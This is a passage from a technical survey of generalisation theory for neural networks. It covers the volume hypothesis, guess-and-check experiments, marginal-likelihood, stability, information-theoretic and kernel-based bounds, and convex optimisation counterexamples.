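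The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so new inputs never coincide with training inputs and the memorised noise does little harm. In the second, there are only a few times as many possible inputs as training examples, so new inputs often repeat training inputs. For an input that appeared once in training, the interpolator repeats its noisy label. A fresh label has its own noise, so the expected loss on that input is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Bartlett and Long construct the two situations so that the interpolator looks the same in both. A bound that depends only on the predictor must be large in the second situation, so it is also large in the first.

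This does not contradict the positive results. Koehler and colleagues point out that the bounds Bartlett and Long rule out cannot use the training error, while the bound of Koehler and colleagues applies only when that error is zero. In the second situation, some inputs appear several times with different labels, so no predictor can fit them all and the training error cannot be zero. Koehler and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs, which excludes the second situation. Their bound holds for any method that finds a low-norm interpolator, so it does not depend on the training procedure, but it does depend on the distribution. They see no reason why a similar bound should not hold for other distributions, but leave this open.

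## How well networks generalise without gradient descent

The bound of Koehler and colleagues does not explain why a training method would find a low-norm interpolator. Good solutions may just be easier to find. The volume hypothesis, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed under that name in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that generalise badly. If this is right, nearly any method that fits the data will generalise, and a bound loses little by ignoring the training procedure.

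Researchers test the hypothesis by replacing gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. Guess and check is far too slow for practical use, but its result depends only on the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

### A bound for networks with random weights

Suppose there are two classes and no label noise. Let $P(S)$, the marginal likelihood, be the probability that a network with random weights labels every example in the training set $S$ correctly. Valle-Pérez and Louis use $P(S)$ to bound the error of a network found by guess and check.

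1. Fix an error rate $\epsilon$, and call a function bad if its population error is at least $\epsilon$. A bad function fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$.
2. Averaged over training sets, the probability that random weights give a function that is bad and still fits is therefore also at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, it is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n/\delta$.
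3. Guess and check keeps only the weights that fit, which have total probability $P(S)$. It therefore returns a bad function with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n/(\delta P(S))$.
4. Set this equal to a small number $\gamma$ and solve for $\epsilon$.

These steps treat $\epsilon$ as fixed, although it has to vary with $P(S)$ and so with the sample. The full theorem allows for this by adding $\ln n$ and replacing $n$ by $n-1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, guess and check returns, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, a network that satisfies

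$$-\ln(1-R(h))<\frac{\ln(1/P(S))+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}.$$

For small errors, the left-hand side is close to $R(h)$. If random weights fit 10,000 examples with probability $P(S) = e^{-1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{434}$, and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.05, the error is at most about 9.7%. If the network instead labelled each input by a coin flip, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound would be 50%, the same as guessing.

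The bound also passes the random-label test, for much the same reason as description-length bounds do. The probabilities of all $2^n$ labellings add up to 1, so only a small share of labellings can have a probability much above $2^{-n}$. Labellings that follow a pattern can be among them if the architecture favours that pattern.

In PAC-Bayes terms, $Q$ is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, and the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(S))$. Valle-Pérez and Louis work with distributions over functions instead of weights and prove that this never makes the divergence larger. Many weight settings compute the same function, and the bound does not depend on how probability is divided among them.

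The value of this bound doesn't depend on how the network is trained, but its proof assumes guess and check. Applying it to SGD requires a further assumption, though a fairly weak one might be enough. Suppose SGD returns no function more than $K$ times as often as guess and check does. Then SGD is at most $K$ times as likely to return a bad function, and dividing $\gamma$ by $K$ compensates for this. The bound grows by $\ln K/(n-1)$, so with 10,000 examples even $K=10^{43}$ adds only about one percentage point.

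### How closely it follows the error

This bound should follow a learning curve, which plots test error against training set size. The probability of fitting $n+1$ examples is the probability of fitting the first $n$, multiplied by the probability that a network which fits those also gets the next one right. Each new example therefore adds roughly the current error to $\ln(1/P(S))$. Dividing this sum by $n$ gives roughly the average error of guess and check over all smaller training sets.

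If that error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the average is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the current error. The bound is then about 2 times the true error for $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.25 times for $\alpha=0.2$. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this for large $n$ if the errors are not too concentrated on particular inputs. Under weaker conditions, the bound is still proportional to the error, but with a different constant.

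Calculating $P(S)$ for a real network is much harder. Valle-Pérez and Louis use the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. $P(S)$ is then the probability that $n$ correlated normal variables all have the right sign. For most architectures, they estimate the correlations from many random networks. They then approximate the probability with expectation propagation, which introduces systematic errors. The result is an estimate of a bound, so it is not strictly guaranteed to hold.

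They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, with the classes merged into two, training each network to zero training error on training sets of several sizes. The estimates of the bound were non-vacuous and rose with the share of corrupted labels. They generally ranked the datasets correctly once the training set was large enough. The slopes of the learning curves depended mostly on the dataset, and the bound had similar slopes. The bound also correctly predicted that a convolutional network would do better with average pooling than with max pooling, and worst with no pooling (pooling merges the signals from neighbouring parts of an image). Among modern architectures, the bound and the test error were clearly correlated, but the differences in error were too small to show whether the remaining disagreements came from SGD or from the approximations.

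Zhang and Louis used this bound as a standard of comparison in their 2025 audit, and it was the one that separated MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50, it also reproduced the different slopes of the three learning curves and rose smoothly with label corruption. It behaved as expected when they permuted pixels.

Its insensitivity to the optimiser is less of an achievement, because the calculation never looks at the trained network. Zhang and Louis call the bound a calibration tool, "not an oracle", and discuss several limits:

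- The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so the bound may miss what finite networks do differently. In particular, it cannot capture feature learning, where training changes what the hidden layers respond to.
- The guarantee is for a network drawn at random from those that fit, while people deploy the one that training returned.
- If one optimiser finds better solutions than another, the bound has the same value for both.
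- The prior may be a poor match for modern networks if it ignores data augmentation or peculiarities of the architecture.

### Does SGD behave like random sampling?

Whether the bound applies to SGD depends on how similar SGD is to guess and check. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from different random starting weights, and stopped each one when it first fitted all the training data. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to every test example, and counted how often training ended at each function. They then used Gaussian processes to estimate how often guess and check would find those functions.

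The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, for datasets that included MNIST, film reviews and radar signals from the ionosphere, and for Adam and other variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both SGD and random sampling concentrated on a tiny set of simple functions with low error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for good solutions comes mainly from the architecture, and that the optimiser has only a second-order effect.

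However, these probabilities are compared on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, where a factor of ten looks small. If SGD finds an accurate function ten times as often as random sampling does, and an inaccurate one a tenth as often, its average error could be much lower even though the probabilities correlate well. The evidence also depends on the networks being wide enough for the Gaussian approximation to work.

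Chiang and colleagues avoided that approximation by running guess and check itself on small networks. They found that, after adjusting for the size of the weights, random networks and SGD-trained networks with similar training loss had similar test accuracy.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is close to zero, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD stops improving the network. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases leaves its classifications unchanged.

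Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed. In almost every case, SGD also improved networks that guess and check had found, even though these networks already fitted all the training images.

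The experiments used at most 32 training images because a random function fits 32 two-class labels only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. In this range, wider networks generalised better with SGD but not with guess and check, even though the probability of fitting the data by chance stayed the same. SGD found solutions farther from the decision boundary as width grew. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check, and either worse or no better with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

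These results contradict the volume hypothesis for small training sets. With 16 images, the typical network that fits them has an error of about 17%, compared with less than 4% for SGD. Any bound for guess and check must therefore be at least about 17%, which is far above SGD's error.

### Larger training sets

Sixteen images rule out very few functions, so typical solutions might generalise better when trained on more images. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which estimated volumes using methods from molecular dynamics, supports this. With larger training sets, typical solutions often generalised as well as or better than those found by carefully tuned SGD, although in one example their advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

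Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) studied the range in between. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes, and convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. Guess and check would take far too long at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

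The algorithm repeatedly proposes to flip a few weights. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is, and is more likely to accept moves to combinations with lower estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which makes further visits less likely. When the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions, and further rounds with smaller adjustments refine them. The slowest run took 645 hours.

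The table gives results for the smallest network. The random-weights column shows the most common test accuracy, in per cent, among weight settings that fit every training image. The last column shows the error of random weights divided by that of gradient descent on the full training set.

| Dataset | Training images | Random weights | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
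| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the two earlier studies. The gap in percentage points does shrink in most cases, but it has to shrink eventually if both methods approach perfect accuracy. The ratio of errors is a stricter test, with mixed results. Random weights still catch up on FashionMNIST by this measure. On MNIST, they fall further behind full-batch gradient descent but catch up with small-batch SGD, partly because SGD reached only 81.7% accuracy with 600 images.

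Dataset size therefore explains some of the conflict, but 600 images are too few to show whether the two methods ever perform equally well. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary networks.

These experiments bear on a 2024 dispute about counting arguments, which use the number of possibilities of each kind to predict what a network will learn. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that, by such reasoning, networks should always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Critics replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions, since a simple function can have vastly more settings than a complicated one. The MNIST results favour counting weight settings. If every possible labelling of the test images counts equally, nearly all are about 10% correct, however many training images there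 are. The typical weight setting that fits 600 training images labels 75% of the test images correctly, which is much closer to what gradient descent achieves, though still 13.5 points short.

### Why random networks compute simple functions

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this preference in untrained networks. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: how much it relied on high frequencies, how much on high-order polynomials, and how poorly it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

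Nearly all ReLU networks with random weights computed simple, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, and layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Network width did not affect complexity.

Only some network designs are therefore biased towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. The complexity of trained networks correlated strongly with that of the same architectures at random weights. Designs biased towards complex functions could do better on tasks that need such functions, such as modular arithmetic.

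This helps explain why training finds networks with short descriptions, a question the compression bounds left open. But a simple function may not be the right one, so a guarantee also requires at least one of the functions the architecture favours to fit the data.

### A theorem for random interpolators

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn that requirement into a bound. They consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, and assume that a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ already approximates the true function. With high probability, guess and check then returns a network whose error is at most of the order of

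$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

ignoring logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. An error here means a prediction that is off by more than a fixed tolerance.

The proof compares volumes in the same way as the marginal-likelihood bound, so it needs only a lower limit on how much of weight space fits the data. This limit comes from a small network inside the large one. In each layer, $w$ units copy the small network, while strongly negative biases keep the other $W-w$ units switched off. The outgoing weights of a switched-off unit have no effect, so they can take any value. Only about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights in each layer have to lie in a narrow interval. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had earlier counted such copies for weights from a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang let every weight vary slightly, since exact copies would have zero volume.

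With $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$, $w=10$ and $d=3$, the large network has about 10 million weights, and its VC dimension can be of the order of 100 million. About 1% of the weights are constrained, and the numerator of the new bound is only 300,000. If constants and logarithms were negligible, a million examples would give a bound of 30%, even though the network has ten times as many weights as examples. But the bound increases with $W$ and $D$, so it does not predict that making a network larger will help.

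The theorem also covers noisy labels, but its bound is much weaker there. If a fraction $q$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound is at least of the order of $Wq$. At a width of $W = 1{,}000$, this exceeds 1 once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### A case where gradient descent is necessary

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can fail completely. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them, so the model is a simplified neural network.

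With activations such as tanh, or with no activation, guess and check becomes no better than drawing random weights without looking at the data when the width is increased. As the width grows, the entries of the product matrix approach independent normal variables. The measured combinations of entries then carry no information about the unmeasured ones, so fitting the measurements does not improve the rest of the matrix. An earlier theorem shows that, with two layers and no activation, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix under suitable conditions.

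Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. If the true matrix has rank one and the measurements meet a standard condition, the probability that guess and check generalises well approaches 1 as layers are added. This second theorem assumes no activation function and a normalised prior. Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends on 5 by 5 matrices with 15 measurements.

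The failure at large width is a problem for bounds that describe only typical solutions, but not for every procedure-independent bound. A 5 by 5 matrix of rank one has only nine degrees of freedom, and there are 15 measurements. A bound that favours low-rank matrices could therefore give a good guarantee for gradient descent's solution, provided it holds for every solution.

The theory and the experiments disagree about how the size of a network affects guess and check.

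| Study | Setting | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | two classes, up to 32 images | little change | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | ten classes, 30 to 600 images | slightly better in five of six cases | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | matrix recovery | worse | better |
| Madhow and Wang | data that a small ReLU network explains | looser bound | looser bound |

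Dataset size cannot explain all of this, because Pakman and colleagues found a benefit from width with as few as 30 images, about as many as Peleg and Hein used. They suggest that the particular networks and datasets are responsible. The two theoretical results are easier to reconcile. Alexander and colleagues let the width grow while the number of measurements stays fixed. The bound of Madhow and Wang is useful only if $n$ is large compared with $wdWD$, so it becomes vacuous in that limit, where guess and check can fail.

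### Measuring the volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples weights just as guess and check or its Bayesian equivalent would. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the version they find more realistic, training may favour some points within a low-loss region, but it reaches each region with probability proportional to the region's volume.

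They estimate the volume of the region around a trained network by moving its weights in random directions until its predictions change by a set amount. Overfitted networks had smaller volumes around them, as the hypothesis predicts. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that random starting weights would fall in this region.

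This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits that an ordinary file uses. As a description length, it would give a far worse bound than rounding each weight to 4 bits. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and the neighbourhood includes only networks whose predictions nearly match the original's. The marginal likelihood counts every network that fits the data, so it could be much larger, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate it for a large language model.

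### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the volume of weight settings near the best solution to predict how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of those settings whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ approaches zero, $V(c)$ shrinks like $c^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. If every change to the weights raises the loss quadratically, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Redundant weights make $\lambda$ smaller.

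For a Bayesian learner with many examples, the theory predicts an expected log loss on new data that exceeds the best possible by about $\lambda/n$. This is because $n$ examples let the learner rule out weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The remaining weights occupy a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume, $\lambda\ln n$, grows by about $\lambda/n$ with each new example. For a million weights and 60,000 examples, the formula gives about 8.3 nats if no weight is redundant, which makes $\lambda$ 500,000, but only 0.017 if $\lambda$ is 1,000. Overparameterised models can therefore generalise well in principle.

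Joar Skalse, a co-author of the study by Mingard and colleagues, accepts the mathematics but denies that it explains why neural networks generalise. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how compactly a model represents a function, and a model can represent strange functions compactly. Skalse gives the example of a model that represents polynomials up to the fourth degree, with 15 parameters arranged so that an implausible polynomial has a smaller $\lambda$ than an obvious one that fits the data equally well. The theory correctly predicts that the learner will prefer the implausible polynomial, but the learner generalises well only if that polynomial happens to be the true one.

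Researchers who work on the theory have largely conceded the point, but they reply that the theory still reduces the problem to the more precise question of why neural networks have small learning coefficients on natural data. The theory also assumes Bayesian learning, so applying it to SGD raises the same doubts as the marginal-likelihood bound.

Pakman and colleagues make a similar criticism of the volume hypothesis itself. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true labels of new data, not only on the architecture and the training set. They think the architecture's preference for simple functions is more fundamental, and that it leads to the large volume of good solutions when the true function is also simple.

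## Bounds that use the training procedure

With small training sets, gradient descent usually generalised better than guess and check. A bound that uses facts about gradient descent might therefore be tighter than one that ignores them. Many such bounds use algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes a model's loss, the model cannot have adapted much to the quirks of its training set. Zhao points out that a stability proof has to control only the model that training returns, not the whole class.

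### Why stability limits the gap

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied a strict form of stability to SGD. Let $A$ be a training method, which may use random numbers, and let $\ell(A(S);z)$ be the loss on example $z$ of the model that $A$ returns for the training set $S$. The method is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\right]\le\epsilon$$

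for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\epsilon$, for the following reasons.

1. Draw a training set $S$ and one extra example $z'$. Make a second training set by putting $z'$ in the place of the $i$-th example of $S$.
2. The model trained on $S$ never saw $z'$, so its expected loss on $z'$ is the expected population loss.
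3. The model trained on the second set did see $z'$. All examples come from the same distribution, so its expected loss on $z'$ equals the first model's expected loss on its own $i$-th training example.
4. The two training sets differ in one example, so the two expected losses on $z'$ differ by at most $\epsilon$. Averaging over $i$ gives the result.

This limits the average gap over many training sets. For a single training set and a loss between 0 and 1, the best known bound is of order $\epsilon\ln n\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) showed that little more than the logarithms could be removed. It gives a stable method whose gap is at least $\epsilon/4+1/(32\sqrt n)$ with probability at least 3/64.

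### Step size and number of steps

Hardt and colleagues find $\epsilon$ for SGD by comparing two runs that start from the same weights and use the examples in the same order, but whose training sets differ in one example. The weights are identical until the runs reach the example that differs. How far apart they can drift afterwards depends on $L$, the greatest length of the loss gradient, and $\beta$, which limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

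If the loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression, and no step size exceeds $2/\beta$, a step on a shared example never moves the two weight vectors further apart. A step of size $\alpha_t$ on the odd example adds at most $2\alpha_tL$ to their distance, and the chance of reaching that example is $1/n$ per step. After $T$ steps this gives

$$\epsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

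With $L=1$, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes through 60,000 examples, the step sizes add up to 6,000 and the bound is 0.2. More data would not reduce the bound, because ten passes would then take proportionally more steps. Only smaller steps or fewer passes would reduce it. Weight decay also tightens the bound, because it gives a convex loss a minimum curvature $\kappa$ in every direction. With a constant step size of at most $1/\beta$ and weights confined to a bounded region, the bound becomes $2L^2/(\kappa n)$ for any number of steps. If $L=1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, that is 0.0033.

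Neural networks have non-convex losses, and there a step on a shared example can stretch the distance by a factor of $1+\alpha_t\beta$. Hardt and colleagues keep this under control by letting the step size shrink as $c/t$. SGD is unlikely to meet the odd example early on, and by the time it does, the steps are too small to amplify the difference much. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}.$$

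In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017) estimated the constants for a convolutional network with 18,000 weights on MNIST. They found $L\approx 78.7$ and $\beta\approx 1{,}692$, and used $c=0.001$. With 60,000 training images, the formula gives 0.07 after one pass, 0.29 after ten and 1.23 after a hundred.

The first two numbers look reasonable, but the step sizes are tiny. Over ten passes, or 600,000 steps, the step sizes add up to only 0.014, little more than one ordinary step of size 0.01. With a constant step size of 0.001, the stretching factor would be 2.7 per step, so the upper bound on how much a difference could grow in a hundred steps would be a factor of $10^{43}$.

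Hardt and colleagues also show that several common tricks improve stability. Dropout and gradient clipping reduce $L$, and weight decay of strength $\mu$ lowers $\beta$ to $\beta-\mu$. The effect of weight decay is negligible for the MNIST network, because a typical $\mu$ is 0.0005 and $\beta$ is over a thousand.

### The random-label objection

The main problem with uniform stability is that its definition covers every pair of neighbouring training sets, including sets with random labels, so $\epsilon$ has the same value whatever the labels are. A better analysis of SGD would not change this. The argument against class-wide bounds therefore applies here too. Because the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points on random labels, $\epsilon$ must be at least about 0.9 for its training procedure, even when the labels are true. Zhang and colleagues, who include Hardt and Recht, made this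 objection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Recht, repeats it and concludes that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep models generalise.

Uniform stability has its worst possible value for any method that fits every training set exactly, however well the method predicts. Suppose we train such a method on a set in which one photograph has the label "cat", then again with that label changed to "dog". The first model classifies the photograph as a cat and the second as a dog, so the error on the original example goes from 0 to 1.

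The theorem for SGD can still give a smaller bound for true labels than for random ones, because the bound grows with the number of steps $T$ and true labels take fewer steps to fit. But random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. If they doubled the number of steps and the bound grew as $T^{0.63}$, as in the MNIST example, a bound of 0.9 for random labels would correspond to 0.58 for true labels. The actual gap for true labels was 0.14.

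The objection shows only that knowing the training procedure is not enough by itself. That knowledge might still help if the bound also uses the data. Zhang and colleagues suggested looking for a weaker notion of stability.

### Stability on typical data

Kuzborskij and Lampert average over training sets and replacement examples instead of taking the worst case. Their bound has the same form as the one for non-convex losses, but replaces $\beta$ with a quantity that depends on the expected curvature at the starting weights, the starting loss and the noise in the gradients. SGD is therefore more stable if it starts in a flat region with a low loss. On MNIST, the new bound was about ten times smaller than the uniform one, and smaller still when training started from partly trained weights.

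This improvement calls for caution for three reasons. The theorem requires $c\le 1/\beta$, which is about 0.0006 for the measured $\beta$, so it does not cover the experiment, which used $c=0.001$. The bound also contains the population loss, which Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated from validation data. Finally, the bound covers only a single pass through the training set, which Valle-Pérez and Louis consider perhaps its most serious limitation. During a first pass, every example is new when SGD reaches it, so the loss just before each update is already a fair test of the current weights.

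### How much the weights reveal

Another way to bring in the data is to ask how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$. The mutual information $I(W;S)$ is zero if the two are independent, and it grows as the weights make it easier to tell which examples training used. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, start from a theorem by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky, which for error rates limits the expected gap to

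$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

The mutual information $I(W;S)$ depends on both the training method and the data distribution. For a million 32-bit weights, it cannot exceed 22.2 million nats. At that maximum, the bound with 60,000 examples is 13.6, the same as the finite-class bound. The true mutual information could be far smaller, but it is hard to estimate. If training is deterministic and the weights are real numbers, it can be infinite.

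Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the infinity by fixing $n$ pairs of examples and flipping a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much information the trained weights contain about the coin flips, and the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. CMI is at most $n\ln 2$, because there are only $n$ flips. However, a deterministic method usually returns different weights for each sequence of flips, so CMI reaches its maximum and the bound is 1.18, which is too large to be informative.

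Harutyunyan and colleagues use the network's predictions in place of its weights. The tightest version of their bound measures how much information the two predictions for a single pair carry about that pair's coin flip. If the network labels both examples correctly whichever one it trained on, the predicted labels carry no information about the flip.

Suppose a network fits all its training examples and has a population error of 1%. If the errors all fall on a fixed 1% of hard examples, which the network gets right only after training on them, then about 2% of pairs contain a hard example, and whether the network gets that example right fully reveals the pair's flip. The bound is then about 2.3%. If every new example instead has the same 1% chance of an error, the bound is about 12%. With random labels in ten classes, the bound rises to 112%, so it passes the random-label test.

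Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the bound closely followed the measured gap, even for a network with 3 million weights trained deterministically on 4,000 examples, where the gap was 1%. However, estimating the bound requires training repeatedly on random halves of $2n$ labelled examples. Each run leaves $n$ examples unused, and one could use those to measure the gap directly.

### Training with added noise

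Adding noise during training limits how much information the weights can contain about the training data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta\tau$ to every weight at each step of SGD, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the temperature. Earlier bounds for SGLD grew with the full size of the gradients, which is large for deep networks.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound that grows only when a training step cannot be predicted exactly from part of the data. The method leaves out one example and uses the others to predict each step. The prediction is exact unless the omitted example is in the current batch, in which case it is off by $\eta\xi$, where $\xi$ reflects how far that example's gradient differs from the others'. This error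 adds $\eta\|\xi\|^2/(4\tau)$ to a divergence of the same kind as in PAC-Bayes bounds.

Suppose training makes ten passes through 60,000 examples in batches of 100, with $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=1/60{,}000$. If the omitted example's gradient always differs from the average by a vector of length 1, then $\|\xi\|=0.01$ in each of the ten steps that use it. The divergence is then 0.15, and the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{0.15/2}\approx 0.27$. If the vector were ten times as long, the bound would be 2.7.

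In experiments on several datasets and architectures, the squared differences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradients. The bounds stayed non-vacuous for many more passes through the data than an earlier bound did. But they were tightest with small steps and a high temperature, and Negrea and colleagues note that SGLD then has difficulty reaching a very low training error. The tightest bounds therefore apply to networks that people would be less likely to use.

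### A bound from the labels and a kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found a bound that one can compute before training. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length 1, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, with only the first layer's weights changing. If the network is wide enough and starts from small random weights, its training depends almost entirely on a matrix $H$ that compares every pair of training inputs:

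$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\left(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\right)}{2\pi}.$$

A function that compares inputs in this way is called a kernel. Let $y$ be the vector of training labels. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, the remaining training error is close to $(I-\eta H)^ky$. Training quickly fits the part of $y$ that lies along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues, and takes much longer over the rest. For a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the population loss is at most about

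$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}.$$

Because the bound uses the inverse of $H$, it is larger for labels that are slow to fit. For labels of $\pm1$ that lie entirely along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $n/10$, the bound is $\sqrt{20/n}$, or 0.045 with 10,000 examples. Random labels spread over all the eigenvectors. Every diagonal entry of $H$ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2, and $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is therefore at least $2n$ on average. That makes the bound about 2 or more, which is vacuous.

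Arora and colleagues checked this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. True labels aligned much more with the top eigenvectors than random labels did, and gradient descent fitted them faster. The complexity measure also clearly distinguished true labels from random ones.

Arora and colleagues use gradient descent only to show that it fits the data without moving the weights far from where they started. They then bound the complexity of the networks within that distance. Any other method that found an equally close solution would have the same guarantee. The bounds for low-norm interpolators work in the same way.

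### Convex problems where the method decides

In some learning problems, the choice of training method determines whether the learner succeeds. The clearest examples come from stochastic convex optimisation, where each example's loss is convex and the learner has to find a weight vector with low expected loss. If the weight vector and the gradients have length at most 1, one pass of SGD over $n$ examples gets within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best expected loss, whatever the number of dimensions.

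Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that minimising the training loss can fail on such problems. In a simple version of their construction, each example is a string of $d$ random bits $a_1,\dots,a_d$, and the loss of a weight vector $w$ is $\sqrt{\sum_j a_jw_j^2}$. The zero vector has zero loss on every example. But with ten training examples and 3,072 coordinates, there is a 95% chance that some coordinate is 0 in all ten strings. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere then has zero training loss but a population loss of 1/2. Adding a small term to the loss can make a bad vector like this one the only minimiser of the training loss.

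This construction needs a number of dimensions exponential in $n$. In 2016 Vitaly Feldman reduced that to a number proportional to $n$, which is closer to the situation of an overparameterised network. Liu and Lu cite both results as the reason uniform convergence over all minimisers cannot give meaningful bounds for SGD on these problems.

Methods other than SGD work too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that adding a penalty such as $\lambda\|w\|^2$ makes the minimiser uniformly stable, however one finds it. Generalisation in this example depends on which minimiser the learner picks, and a bound could express that through the solution's norm.

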